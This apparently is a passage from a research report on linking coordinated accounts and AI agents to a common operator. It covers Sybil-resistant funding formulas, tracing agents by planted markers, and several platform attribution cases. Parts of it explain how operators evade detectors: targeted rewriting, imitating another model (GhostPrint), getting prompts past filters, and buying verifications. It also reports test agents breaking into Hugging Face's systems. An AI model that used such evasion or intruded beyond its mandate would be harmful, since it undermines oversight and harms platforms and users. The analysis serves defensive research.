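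Human review protects users only if it takes place. In July 2026 Discord, a chat platform, admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 people, some of them for posting pictures of chessboards or Minecraft inventories. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) explains that Discord's software matches images against known harmful material, and staff are supposed to review the matches before anyone loses an account. A bug interfered with that review. The bans had been going on since May (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*). These errors came from image matching, but a system that links accounts could fail in the same way if it relies on human review.

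It is hard to find out how often platforms wrongly ban people for having linked accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in Anthropic's figures for the previous six months. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 of them won, which is 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The error rate may be lower than 11%, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, and higher than 0.4%, because some innocent users never appeal. The figures also cover bans for every reason, not only linked accounts.

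Individual complaints are more relevant but harder to check. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post on a Google forum, vrbarros suspected that security software had mistaken several parallel chats for a script. The reply announced an automated unban for all affected accounts but didn't confirm the explanation. DL News reported on people who said they were legitimate users and had missed out on free tokens from the crypto projects ZKsync and LayerZero. Some probably were legitimate, but a Sybil operator who missed out would make the same claim.

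### Counting correlated accounts as less than one voice each

When the number of accounts affects a result, such as a vote or a rating, a platform can give suspected accounts less weight instead of banning them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that ten accounts share one operator and a 30% chance that they have ten different operators. The expected number of operators is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so each account could count as 0.37 of a vote. If the suspicion is wrong, ten innocent people lose some influence but keep their accounts.

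Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, has used discounts of this kind with real money. It adds subsidies to people's donations by a formula called quadratic funding. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The subsidy is this total minus the donations. One person who gives $100 attracts no subsidy, because the square of √100 is 100. A hundred people who give $1 each attract $9,900, because their square roots add up to 100 and the square of 100 is 10,000. (Gitcoin then scales all subsidies to fit a fixed budget.) The formula rewards broad support, but it also rewards anyone who splits $100 among 100 fake donors.

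Quadratic voting has the same weakness. As *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) explains, someone with 100 times as many tokens gets only ten times as many votes, but this assumes one account per person. Someone who splits 100 tokens among 100 accounts gets 100 votes instead of ten.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a discount for each pair of donors, based on how much they give to the same projects. In Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, each pair's contribution to the subsidy is multiplied by

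k = M / (M + T)

where T measures the pair's overlap and M is a number that the platform chooses. For two donors who give the same amount to one project, T equals that amount. With M set at $10, two donors who give $90 each have k = 10 / 100 = 0.1, so their subsidy falls from $180 to $18. However much they give, two donors can never extract more than 2M, or $20.

The discount works well against a few large donors but poorly against many small ones. If 100 fake donors give $1 each to one project, every pair has k = 10 / 11, and the subsidy falls only from $9,900 to $9,000. An operator with thousands of cheap accounts would lose little of the subsidy.

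Another approach is to combine similar donors before applying the formula. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* gives the example of four employees who support a project because their company told them to. Their donations aren't independent judgements, but identity checks wouldn't detect this because the employees are four real people. If each gives $1, the ordinary formula produces (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16. Treating them as one donor of $4 produces $4, so the project receives no subsidy.

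It is hard to decide which accounts belong together. Gitcoin tried grouping donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects, but dropped the idea because of a flaw described in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025). An operator could give most of each account's money to the same project and a few cents to a different combination of other projects, which would put every account in its own group. With ten projects, there are 512 combinations that include the operator's favourite.

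The version Gitcoin adopted treats the donors to each project as a group. Someone who gives half their money to project P and half to project Q belongs half to each group. To calculate P's subsidy, the algorithm goes through every pair of groups and counts only donations to P from people who belong to only one of the two. It weights each donation by the donor's share in that group, totals the weighted donations for each group, and takes the square root of the product of the two totals. Each pair counts twice, once in each order.

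The effect is easiest to see with just two donors, each with $10 to give:

| What the two donors support | Ordinary subsidy for P | Discounted subsidy for P |
|---|---|---|
| Both give $10 to P | $20 | $0 |
| Both give $5 to P and $5 to Q | $10 | $0 |
| One gives $5 each to P and Q, the other $5 each to P and R | $10 | $5 |

In the last row, each donor's $5 counts half, so each side has $2.50. The discounted subsidy is twice the square root of 2.50 × 2.50, or $5. Token donations to other projects no longer help much. If the donors in the last row gave $9 to P and $1 to Q or R, each would belong only one tenth to the other group, and the discounted subsidy would be $1.80 instead of $5.

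Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes a case that suits this rule. A project called Crypto Babes Club received donations from 207 wallets that were all created at about the same time, gave similar amounts, and supported no other project. The wallets look like they belong to one operator, but the discount doesn't require anyone to prove it, because donors who support only one project add nothing to its subsidy, whether they are fake accounts or real fans.

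Miller and colleagues report that 32 of the 38 funding rounds since late 2023 used this method or a blend of it with the ordinary formula, distributing about $4 million. All eight round managers they interviewed thought the method distributed money better, though four worried that it gave people less reason to take part. The sample is small, and one of the researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

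One manager objected that the method penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion. As the table's second row shows, two strangers who both decide that P and Q are the best projects earn P no subsidy, just as two fake accounts would. Gitcoin advises against using the method in close-knit communities and warns that it may hurt new projects. When a reader raised a similar objection to the pairwise discount, Buterin agreed that it disadvantages people with strong shared preferences, but argued that close groups already have other ways to cooperate and so need the subsidy less.

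How much this objection matters for AI agents depends on the purpose of the count. If ten agents with different operators review a product using the same model, they may all make the same mistake, so it is reasonable to count them as fewer than ten opinions. But if each operator is entitled to a vote, the same discount would reduce people's influence merely because they chose a popular model. A platform therefore needs evidence of a common operator before it discounts votes, but often doesn't need it to discount reviews.

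## What model providers and platforms can see

An outsider has to infer who runs a group of accounts from how the accounts behave. A model provider may be able to identify the operator from its billing records, but it can't easily tell which of its millions of requests to look at without seeing what the agents did elsewhere.

### Two halves of the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the evidence visible to the victim. From a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. It also suspected that the agents ran on a harness built for security research. It couldn't identify the model or tell whether the attacker was using a hosted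 model or an open one.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside its research network on 27 June, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. They knew whose agents these were but let the test continue. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face because its investigation had found login credentials that Hugging Face needed to replace. OpenAI concluded only then that its agents were probably behind the intrusion, which had ended a week earlier.

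Those credentials were useful partly because both companies could recognise them. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a shared clue of this kind deliberately.

### Tracing an agent by what it reads

Chocron and colleagues' procedure needs an investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, and a provider that keeps logs for each customer account:

1. The investigator puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages, a message will do. Otherwise the investigator has to guess where the agent will go next, such as the next server in a range it is scanning.
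2. The investigator records when the agent read the content, using the message's timestamp or an alert that goes off when something opens the file.
3. The provider searches the inputs of all sessions that were active around that time. A short window leaves fewer sessions to search and fewer chances of a coincidence.
4. A session counts as a match if it contains at least *m* of the *k* markers that the investigator planted. The provider ranks the matching sessions, then either deals with the customers itself or passes the results to the investigator.

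Chocron and colleagues argue that the only consequence of guessing the agent's route wrong is missing the agent. That seems too optimistic for content on a public page, because someone else's agent could read the content first, and the search would then lead to the wrong customer.

The simplest marker is an exact string, with *k* and *m* both equal to 1. In the tests, the search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's response. However, an agent's software may remove a string before the model receives it. When a filter stripped out tracking data, 90% of the identifiers in filenames got through, but only 24% of those in a page's metadata tags did.

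Exact strings are also useless against an operator who has a second model paraphrase everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues instead use markers carried by meaning, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech, or the purpose and layout of a web page. A paraphrase of an angry message normally still sounds angry. Because many callers are angry, one property isn't enough to identify anyone, so the investigator draws a secret combination from a longer list and the provider uses a trained classifier to look for it.

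### Detection rates and false matches

The researchers tested meaning-based markers on artificial conversations, on web pages, and on an agent solving hacking exercises. These results are for five markers:

| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion (%) | Found after paraphrasing (%) | Found after targeted rewriting (%) | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
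| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4 | 83.1 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 3.6 |

The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be somewhat too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and so gave the classifier more text in which to find the properties.

False matches are the larger problem. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the one true match. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine markers, would cut the false matches to about 20 but detect only 79% of marked conversations. Repeating the test with a new combination of markers is probably better. If errors were independent, only about two of 10,000 unrelated customers with one conversation each would match twice, while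 the right customer would match twice 93% of the time. But a call centre with thousands of angry callers might match every time, so the provider would have to account for the volume and subject of each customer's traffic.

### What evasion costs

Paraphrasing does little to weaken meaning-based markers, but an operator who knows the list of possible properties can look for each one and rewrite it. This targeted rewriting, shown in the table, worked very well in conversations.

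The operator doesn't know which properties the investigator chose, so a fixed filter has to remove many of the properties on the list. Suppose the list has 30 properties, and the investigator chooses five and counts a match when at least three of them appear. An operator who reliably removed 15 of the 30 would escape half of the time, and would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping.

Chocron and colleagues argue that this rewriting ruins the agent's work, because the properties are part of what it needs to understand. In conversations with nine markers, rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of names and 27% of numbers, yet the search still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. With five markers, rewriting defeated most searches, but the researchers didn't measure the damage, so we don't yet know how much an operator loses by evading successfully.

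For the hacking agent, rewriting reduced the share of exercises solved from 39% to 17% with six markers and from 31% to 9% with seven. The agent solved 46% of exercises on unmarked pages, so the markers may have made the exercises harder. The model doing the rewriting was small, a copy of the agent's Qwen 3.5-9B. A stronger model could probably hide the markers with a smaller drop in exercises solved.

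An operator could instead discard every session that contains enough properties from the list. This stops all matches, but at the stricter settings it also discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. A scammer who pays almost nothing per conversation might accept that loss, but a company running a targeted campaign probably wouldn't.

### From one agent to a group of accounts

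Chocron and colleagues tested their procedure only for tracing single sessions. It could probably also link accounts, which is a fairly direct inference from its design.

An investigator who suspects that 20 forum accounts have one operator can send each a private message containing a different random string. The model provider can then look up which customers' agents received the strings. If 18 of the 20 appear under one customer account, those 18 forum accounts almost certainly depend on the same customer. The messages need to be private because every agent that reads a public thread will pass the same string to its provider, so agents run by unrelated people could seem to have been in contact with one another.

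With meaning-based markers, each forum account would need its own combination, and the provider could occasionally confuse them. In the conversation tests, a search for the wrong combination matched 1.9% of the time when the threshold for a match was five out of nine.

Accounts that share a customer don't always share an operator. If the customer is a hosted agent service, the 18 accounts might belong to 18 different users, and only the service's records could tell them apart. One operator can also look like several by opening a separate customer account for each agent. The provider would then have to link the accounts through payment cards, network addresses and prompts.

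### Anthropic and 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic used records of that kind in the case behind its accusation against Kimi's maker. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese AI companies trained their models on Claude's answers, which they collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic described |
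|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The figures are consistent with Anthropic's total of more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. A busy individual could easily send that many. According to Anthropic, the campaigns were recognizable because variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

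Linking the accounts to each other and identifying the company behind them required different evidence. Anthropic says the companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A reseller that pays for many accounts and spreads requests among them would also produce shared payment methods and coordinated timing. For DeepSeek, those two signs therefore show that the accounts belonged together but not that DeepSeek was behind them, and the case for naming it depends much more on the metadata.

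When a new Claude model was released, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests central control of the accounts, though many ordinary customers also switch quickly.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said industry partners had corroborated some of them. It didn't publish the metadata, a list of accounts or an estimate of its error rate, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also competes with the three companies and presented the findings as support for export controls. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

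### OpenAI and the operators' own paperwork

Prompts can contain information that no payment record would. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one originating in Russia and one in Iran.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI rarely saw them create material for the campaign itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports described a supposed research institute in Latin America, which the operators apparently controlled through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The institute's employees seem not to have known they were working for Russians. A fingerprint of the published text could have missed the operators' link to the institute, since people or other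 models may have written that text.

Such paperwork can also mislead. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. An investigator who trusted the reports could link the group to other people's accounts or campaigns.

The Iranian group drafted emails to editors under seven false names, and OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under those names. OpenAI could therefore link the seven names to one group of customer accounts, but it couldn't identify the operator, which it thought looked like a commercial firm working for hire.

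Sometimes the first clue comes from a platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that its investigation of a scam operation in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. WhatsApp had noticed the behaviour and OpenAI could look for the prompts, which is a much less formal version of Chocron and colleagues' procedure.

### X and 200,000 accounts

In late August 2026, X announced it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) claims far more in its headline than 200 accounts can support.

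According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments*, X published a few example posts but no list of accounts. X also didn't explain what the other 199,800 accounts were posting. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. Without the list of accounts or the method X used to link them, nobody outside X can estimate how many of the links are false.

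DiResta used to analyse platforms' takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. She explains that a platform's technical records may give it good reason to think a network operates from China, but they don't always establish who runs it or whether the government directs it.

The best public evidence about the X accounts came from another company, OpenAI. In June, its *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) had described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of various Americans. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the users asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and had ChatGPT polish their work reports. According to DiResta, OpenAI connected them to a private technology company that worked for provincial governments.

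Engadget noticed that X's examples included illustrations from OpenAI's report. An image that ChatGPT made for one customer and that later appeared on X links OpenAI's records to X's. The first X account to post the image is strongly connected to that customer, but later accounts may only have copied it, especially after OpenAI published it. At best, this evidence covers the accounts that posted the images, not the other 199,800.

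X's announcement came nearly three months after OpenAI's report. DiResta contrasts this with October 2022, when Twitter (now X) gave researchers the posts of six networks from China and Iran. The researchers could check Twitter's claims and measure the networks' effect, which was small. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed part of the 2026 network without X's help and found that it had essentially no audience either.

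### Open models and missing logs

A provider may have no logs to search when operators use an open model. In September 2026 The New York Times reported on influence campaigns by Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms, all using open Chinese models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, the agents opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted from them. US officials called it one of the first cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign.

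One of the firms was IntelEye, founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. It reportedly used a DeepSeek model to run about 1,000 accounts that posted about the coming Israeli election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, confirmed that the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, though only about 1,000 worked. He denied that this was an influence campaign and described it as defensive research.

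The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. An investigator looking for accounts that push the same message could easily have put them in two opposing groups. Buying accounts also makes sign-up records weaker evidence, because IntelEye may have had nothing to do with the original registrations.

Logs may exist even when agents run on an open model, because many operators rent open models from companies such as Fireworks AI. Chocron and colleagues' procedure covers those companies too, but it fails when the operator runs the model on private machines. The investigator then has only the platforms' records and the agents' behaviour to go on.

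### Resellers and several providers

When an operator buys access through a reseller, the logs exist but lead to the wrong party. Okta, an identity-management company, investigated a service called Poison Claude, which sold cheap access to Claude through a pool of accounts with free credits. It sent each customer's requests through one of these accounts without telling the customer which. A page its owners had left exposed listed 881 users.

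If two strangers used such a service, markers sent to their agents could appear under the same customer account, creating a false link. Markers sent repeatedly to one agent could also appear under several accounts, hiding a real link, though this would at least be a sign to the provider that it was dealing with a pool.

Like the operators of any gateway, Poison Claude's owners could tell their customers apart, but they have little reason to cooperate with an investigator. Many such services accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details. Okta also warns that resellers may advertise an expensive model and deliver a cheaper one, so even an agent's operator may be wrong about which model it uses.

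An operator can also divide the work between legitimate providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone hacker who used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had part of the record of the attacks. An investigator can ask every provider to search for the same markers, but the search will find nothing at a provider that refuses to take part or has already deleted its logs.

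### Privacy

Searching for meaning-based markers means running a classifier over the conversations of everyone active at the time, nearly all of whom have no connection to the case. Chocron and colleagues' design limits the intrusion by keeping the search inside the provider, so the investigator never reads unrelated conversations. They also recommend letting only authorised parties make requests, recording every request for audit, and having the provider review the results before anyone acts on them.

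These safeguards matter most when the provider passes names to the police. With 150 false matches and one true one, handing over every candidate would expose 150 innocent customers. Even an accurate search can be dangerous, because a government could use it to identify a critic who runs an anonymous agent. The search would work the same way for a critic as for a scammer, so protecting the critic depends on who may request a search and whether the provider can refuse.

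## How far operators can vary the signals, and at what cost

An operator who wants accounts to look unrelated can change almost any single signal. It is much harder to change all of them, for every account, and still get something useful out of the accounts. This table ranks the signals from cheapest to most expensive to vary:

| Signal | What varying it costs | Measured effect | If the detector adapts |
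|---|---|---|---|
| Declared model name | One instruction | Accuracy fell from 95% to 8% | Writing still identified 77% |
| Timing | Slower agents | Large drop | Mostly recovered |
| Wording | Rewriting each post, with some loss of meaning | Up to 92% of matches missed | Not tested on authors |
| Network address | Rented connections | One team appeared on 34 networks | Not tested |
| Model | Different quality and price | Imitation passed one test 76–95% of the time | Not tested |
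| Harness | New software to set up and test | F1 fell to 0.10–0.21 | Recovered to 0.74–0.81 |
| Configuration | A separate persona to maintain for each account | Not measured | Not tested |
| Goal | The accounts' usefulness | Not measured | Not tested |

The table's order is partly a judgement, because the experiments measured how much detector performance fell and hardly any measured what the changes would require of an operator. The lower half rests mostly on reasoning about how much work each change involves.

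### Names, timing and addresses

An operator can make an agent give a false model name by adding one sentence to its instructions, as the concealment test by Pasquini and colleagues showed. The only drawback of random delays is the added time. Pausing for an average of 2.5 seconds before each of 100 actions would add about four minutes to a session.

Websites can also respond with little effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues approached full accuracy with about a third of their training sessions, and retraining took seconds. A classifier trained on both ordinary and scripted shopping sessions scored about 0.9 on each, so a site would need labelled examples of both kinds but wouldn't need to know in advance which it was facing.

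That recovery applies to identifying the model, not to linking accounts by when they post. If an operator spreads the posts of 50 accounts over a month, the overlap in their posting times disappears, and retraining can't bring it back.

Addresses cost more because the operator has to keep renting them. Sellers of fake accounts route customers' traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Some platforms ban an address after a failed registration, so a mistake can make it unusable there. For an account that posts a lot, rewriting every post could cost more than renting an address, which would reverse their order in the ranking.

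### Rewriting the text

The best evidence on wording comes from tests on human authors. In *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), Alperin, Leekha and colleagues tested a verifier, a program that judges whether two texts have the same author. They had language models rewrite one text in each pair that the verifier had correctly matched. After the most effective rewriting, it missed 83% of the matches in fan fiction and 92% in celebrities' tweets. The verifier remained effective until about 50% to 60% of a text had changed, so light editing does little to hide authorship.

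Heavy rewriting can damage the message. The rewriter that best preserved the meaning of tweets fooled the verifier only 54% of the time. In one fan fiction passage, a burst of light makes Voldemort and his Death Eaters vanish from Hogwarts. The most effective rewriting method for fan fiction reduced this to a fight "causing the enemy's demise". Losing such detail hardly matters for a spam account, but it could ruin a post that has to make a specific argument.

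Alperin and colleagues didn't retrain the verifier on rewritten text. Retraining might well help, since Sun and colleagues' model classifier worked well on paraphrases after training on them, but identifying a model is easier than recognising a person.

Changing an agent's words doesn't change its actions. Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR, their attribution method for coding agents, on six models instructed to hide or alter their identity. Its accuracy stayed at 100% in one harness and fell from 97% to 92% in another. When the researchers altered the agents' final replies, LIDAR's accuracy didn't change, while the accuracy of a method that compares text fell by 67 percentage points in one harness and 33 in the other. The researchers didn't test an agent that deliberately copied another model's way of working.

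### Switching or imitating a model

Switching models can be as simple as changing a setting, but the number of good models is limited. If an operator divides 100 accounts equally among ten models, 450 of the 4,950 pairs of accounts still share a model. Some accounts will also run on weaker or more expensive models than the operator would otherwise choose.

An alternative is to train one model to pass as another. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied this as a kind of fraud, in which a company sells access to a large model but secretly serves a small one. Their method, GhostPrint, gives the small model some inexpensive extra training on the large one's answers. They tried it on three pairs of open models, each from a single family, against three identification tests:

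| Test | Small model passes as large, before training (%) | After training (%) | Real large model passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12 | 76–95 | 81–92 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 7–29 | 59–71 | 77–99 |
| Model Equality Testing | 7–43 | 23–60 | 97–100 |

Model Equality Testing, which statistically compares whole sets of answers, was the hardest method to fool, even with only ten answers. With 1,000 it rejected all the imitations, but an investigator could not get nearly that many from a stranger's forum account.

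The results also make the imitations look better than they are, because each figure comes from the best of six trained versions. The version of Gemma that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed Model Equality Testing only 13% of the time. A combined version used for all three tests did nearly as well on LLMmap, at 77% to 86%, but no better than before on Model Equality Testing.

Imitating a model from another family mostly failed against LLMmap, with success rates of 0% and 6%. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against Sun and colleagues' classifier, but that classifier distinguished between just two models, so the imitation only had to look more like the target than like the original model.

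Imitation also didn't make the small models more knowledgeable. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test stayed at 38%, compared with 59% for the model it was imitating, so hard questions could expose an imitation that has the right style. The method requires a model whose weights the operator can change, and the researchers didn't try it on the largest models.

GhostPrint assumes that the imitator knew how the tests worked, and the tests didn't adapt afterwards. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, the detector adapted last. The side that adapted last did well in both cases, so neither result shows which side would do better if both kept adapting.

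Operators may also try to block identifying questions before the model reads them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a method called LLMPrint, which checks whether a suspect model derives from a known one. About 95% of its questions got past one filter and 81% past another. Using only the questions that got through, LLMPrint still recognised more than 92% of derived models, with almost no false matches. But it needs about 300 questions, so it suits a company checking a rival's service better than an investigator messaging an account.

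### Harnesses, configurations and goals

Several good harnesses are free, but an operator who switches has to reconnect the agent's tools and memory and check that everything works. A private harness costs more, and any trace of it is stronger evidence of a common operator because nobody else uses it.

Configurations are expensive to vary because superficial changes may not be enough. White and colleagues' method can still match two accounts that use reworded versions of one system prompt. To be really different, each account needs its own interests, opinions and memories, and has to stay consistent with what it said months ago. A language model can write a persona in seconds, but no study measured the cost of maintaining thousands of them.

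The goal ranks last because an operator can't vary it freely without giving up the reason for having the accounts. It is also the least studied signal, and this rank depends on the argument in the next part.

### The accounts still have to converge

Fifty accounts that exist to promote one product must eventually promote it. Park and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks on AI agents. An attacker can reword a prompt or change its timing, but reordering an agent's tool calls can't remove the calls that the attack requires. Their results under fixed evasion fit this argument, though an attacker who could see the method's scores might do better. Defences against markers carried by meaning face a similar limit.

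An operator can hide the accounts' goal among unrelated posts. The fox8 botnet posted about 30 tweets for every one that linked to its three websites, but the links still revealed its goal.

An operator who spreads posts over a longer period can make their timing less revealing, but the accounts will still converge on the same subjects. If fifty accounts each praise the same obscure product once, at different times during a year, an investigator with a long enough record can find the overlap. The overlap is weaker evidence if the product is popular, because thousands of real customers will have praised it too.

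Using few accounts is a better defence, because three accounts that like the same restaurant look like three separate customers. The operator loses scale, which matters a lot in a vote among thousands but very little in a discussion among ten.

### Variation has to look like other people's

Making accounts as different as possible can backfire, because real users differ less than that. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, asked GPT-4o to imitate the writers of emails, text messages and tweets. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the real writers' texts. Some verification methods rejected the imitations more reliably than texts by other people. On emails, one method's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations. Zeng and Nini think the excess variety partly explains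 this. The four heavy commenters on Moltbook also stood out for their variety.

The same problem affects choices such as which model each account uses. Suppose 40% of a platform's accounts use the most popular of four models, and an operator divides 100 accounts equally among the four, so that only 25 use the popular one. A random group of 100 independent accounts would have 25 or fewer on that model only about once in 1,000 tries. If the operator had eight accounts, two would use the popular model, and a random group of eight would have two or fewer about 32% of the time. The equal split can therefore be detected among 100 accounts but not among eight.

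This check is useful only after another method has flagged a suspicious group, and it requires knowing how real users are distributed. A patient operator can study public posts and copy their timing and length. The platform has a lasting advantage with signals only it can see, such as the mix of browsers and networks among its ordinary users.

### Every account needs a past

A new account with no history has little credibility, and a group of accounts created on the same day is suspicious in itself. An operator can buy older accounts instead. The University of Cambridge describes small vendors that resell existing accounts or create and "farm" new ones. But the quality is uncertain, and most of the accounts IntelEye bought didn't work. Purchased accounts can also mislead investigators, because two unrelated buyers may get accounts that share a registration date and network if the same vendor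 made them.

Account age is probably the least effective of the three limits against a patient operator. An operator can age 1,000 accounts as easily as one by waiting a year, and agents can write plausible posts in the meantime. An operator with five accounts could write the posts by hand or borrow accounts that real people have used for years.

A long history gives investigators more to compare. White and colleagues' method, for example, became much more accurate with more conversations per agent. As an account builds up a history, it therefore becomes less suspicious but easier to link by style.

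All three limits seem to work best against an operator who needs many accounts quickly. This is an inference, because none of the evasion studies included an operator who waited for months or ran only a handful of accounts.

### What 1,000 accounts cost

Most platforms require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and a market exists to get around this. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index follows the prices that vendors charge for receiving such codes on more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the study behind it, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It covers the year to July 2025, and the University of Cambridge gives these average prices:

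| By country | Price | By platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", The Jerusalem Post reported. Verifying all 106,916 X handles that Zerhoudi and colleagues found attached to Moltbook agents would have cost about $10,700 at $0.10 each. In September 2025, vendors suspended verifications registered in Russia after a change in the law, so the Russian price is out of date.

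The listed price of a verification can understate its real cost, because some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If vendors charge for failures, a $0.26 verification costs about $0.29 per success at a 90% success rate and $1.24 at 21%. Numbers from physical SIM cards work better than virtual ones, which platforms have learned to recognise.

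Verification is only one of an operator's costs. In this example, the $0.29 comes from the index and the other two prices are invented. The operator pays $5,000 once for software to run the accounts, then $1 per account per month for a network connection and model use, and ages the accounts for six months:

| | 10 accounts | 1,000 accounts | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (one-off) | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
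| Verification | $3 | $289 | $2,889 |
| Six months' upkeep | $60 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,063** | **$11,289** | **$67,889** |
| **Per account** | **$506** | **$11.29** | **$6.79** |

With 1,000 accounts, verification makes up less than 3% of the total cost, so doubling its price would hardly deter anyone. But at Japan's price, the total would rise by almost half, to about $16,500. The Cambridge team argues for regulating SIM cards partly for this reason. On Facebook or Instagram, an operator could register the accounts in a cheaper country, because most users can't tell where an account was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, which makes this harder and may explain why their verification prices rose by 15% and 12% before national elections.

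The table also shows why large operations leave evidence. Spreading one piece of software across 10,000 accounts makes each account cheap, but it also gives them all the same harness and the same habits. An operator could avoid this by paying for separate software for every 100 accounts, but in the example that would raise the software bill from $5,000 to $500,000.

### False flags

An operator who can copy another operator's signal can use it to frame them. For example, a company could run obviously fake accounts that praise a competitor, then report the competitor for cheating.

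Copying a person's writing is possible but unreliable. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an early experiment in which ordinary people read 2,500 words by the novelist Cormac McCarthy and then wrote about their day in his style. Some classifiers attributed half of the results to McCarthy. Alperin and colleagues had language models rewrite fan fiction in the style of five prolific writers. Their main method fooled the verifier between 35% and 75% of the time, depending on the writer. For four of the five, it worked better with three sample stories than with all the stories available.

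Zeng and Nini found the opposite. Six verification methods rejected most of GPT-4o's imitations, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a single sentence. The results may differ partly because Alperin and colleagues attacked a single verifier with methods built for imitation, while Zeng and Nini used only prompts. Zeng and Nini's evidence is also narrow, because GPT-4o rewrote only one source text for each kind of writing.

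Newer models still struggle to imitate individual writers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Most failed, and their texts kept the models' own writing habits. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than people repeat themselves. Reviewers with a consistent style were easier to imitate.

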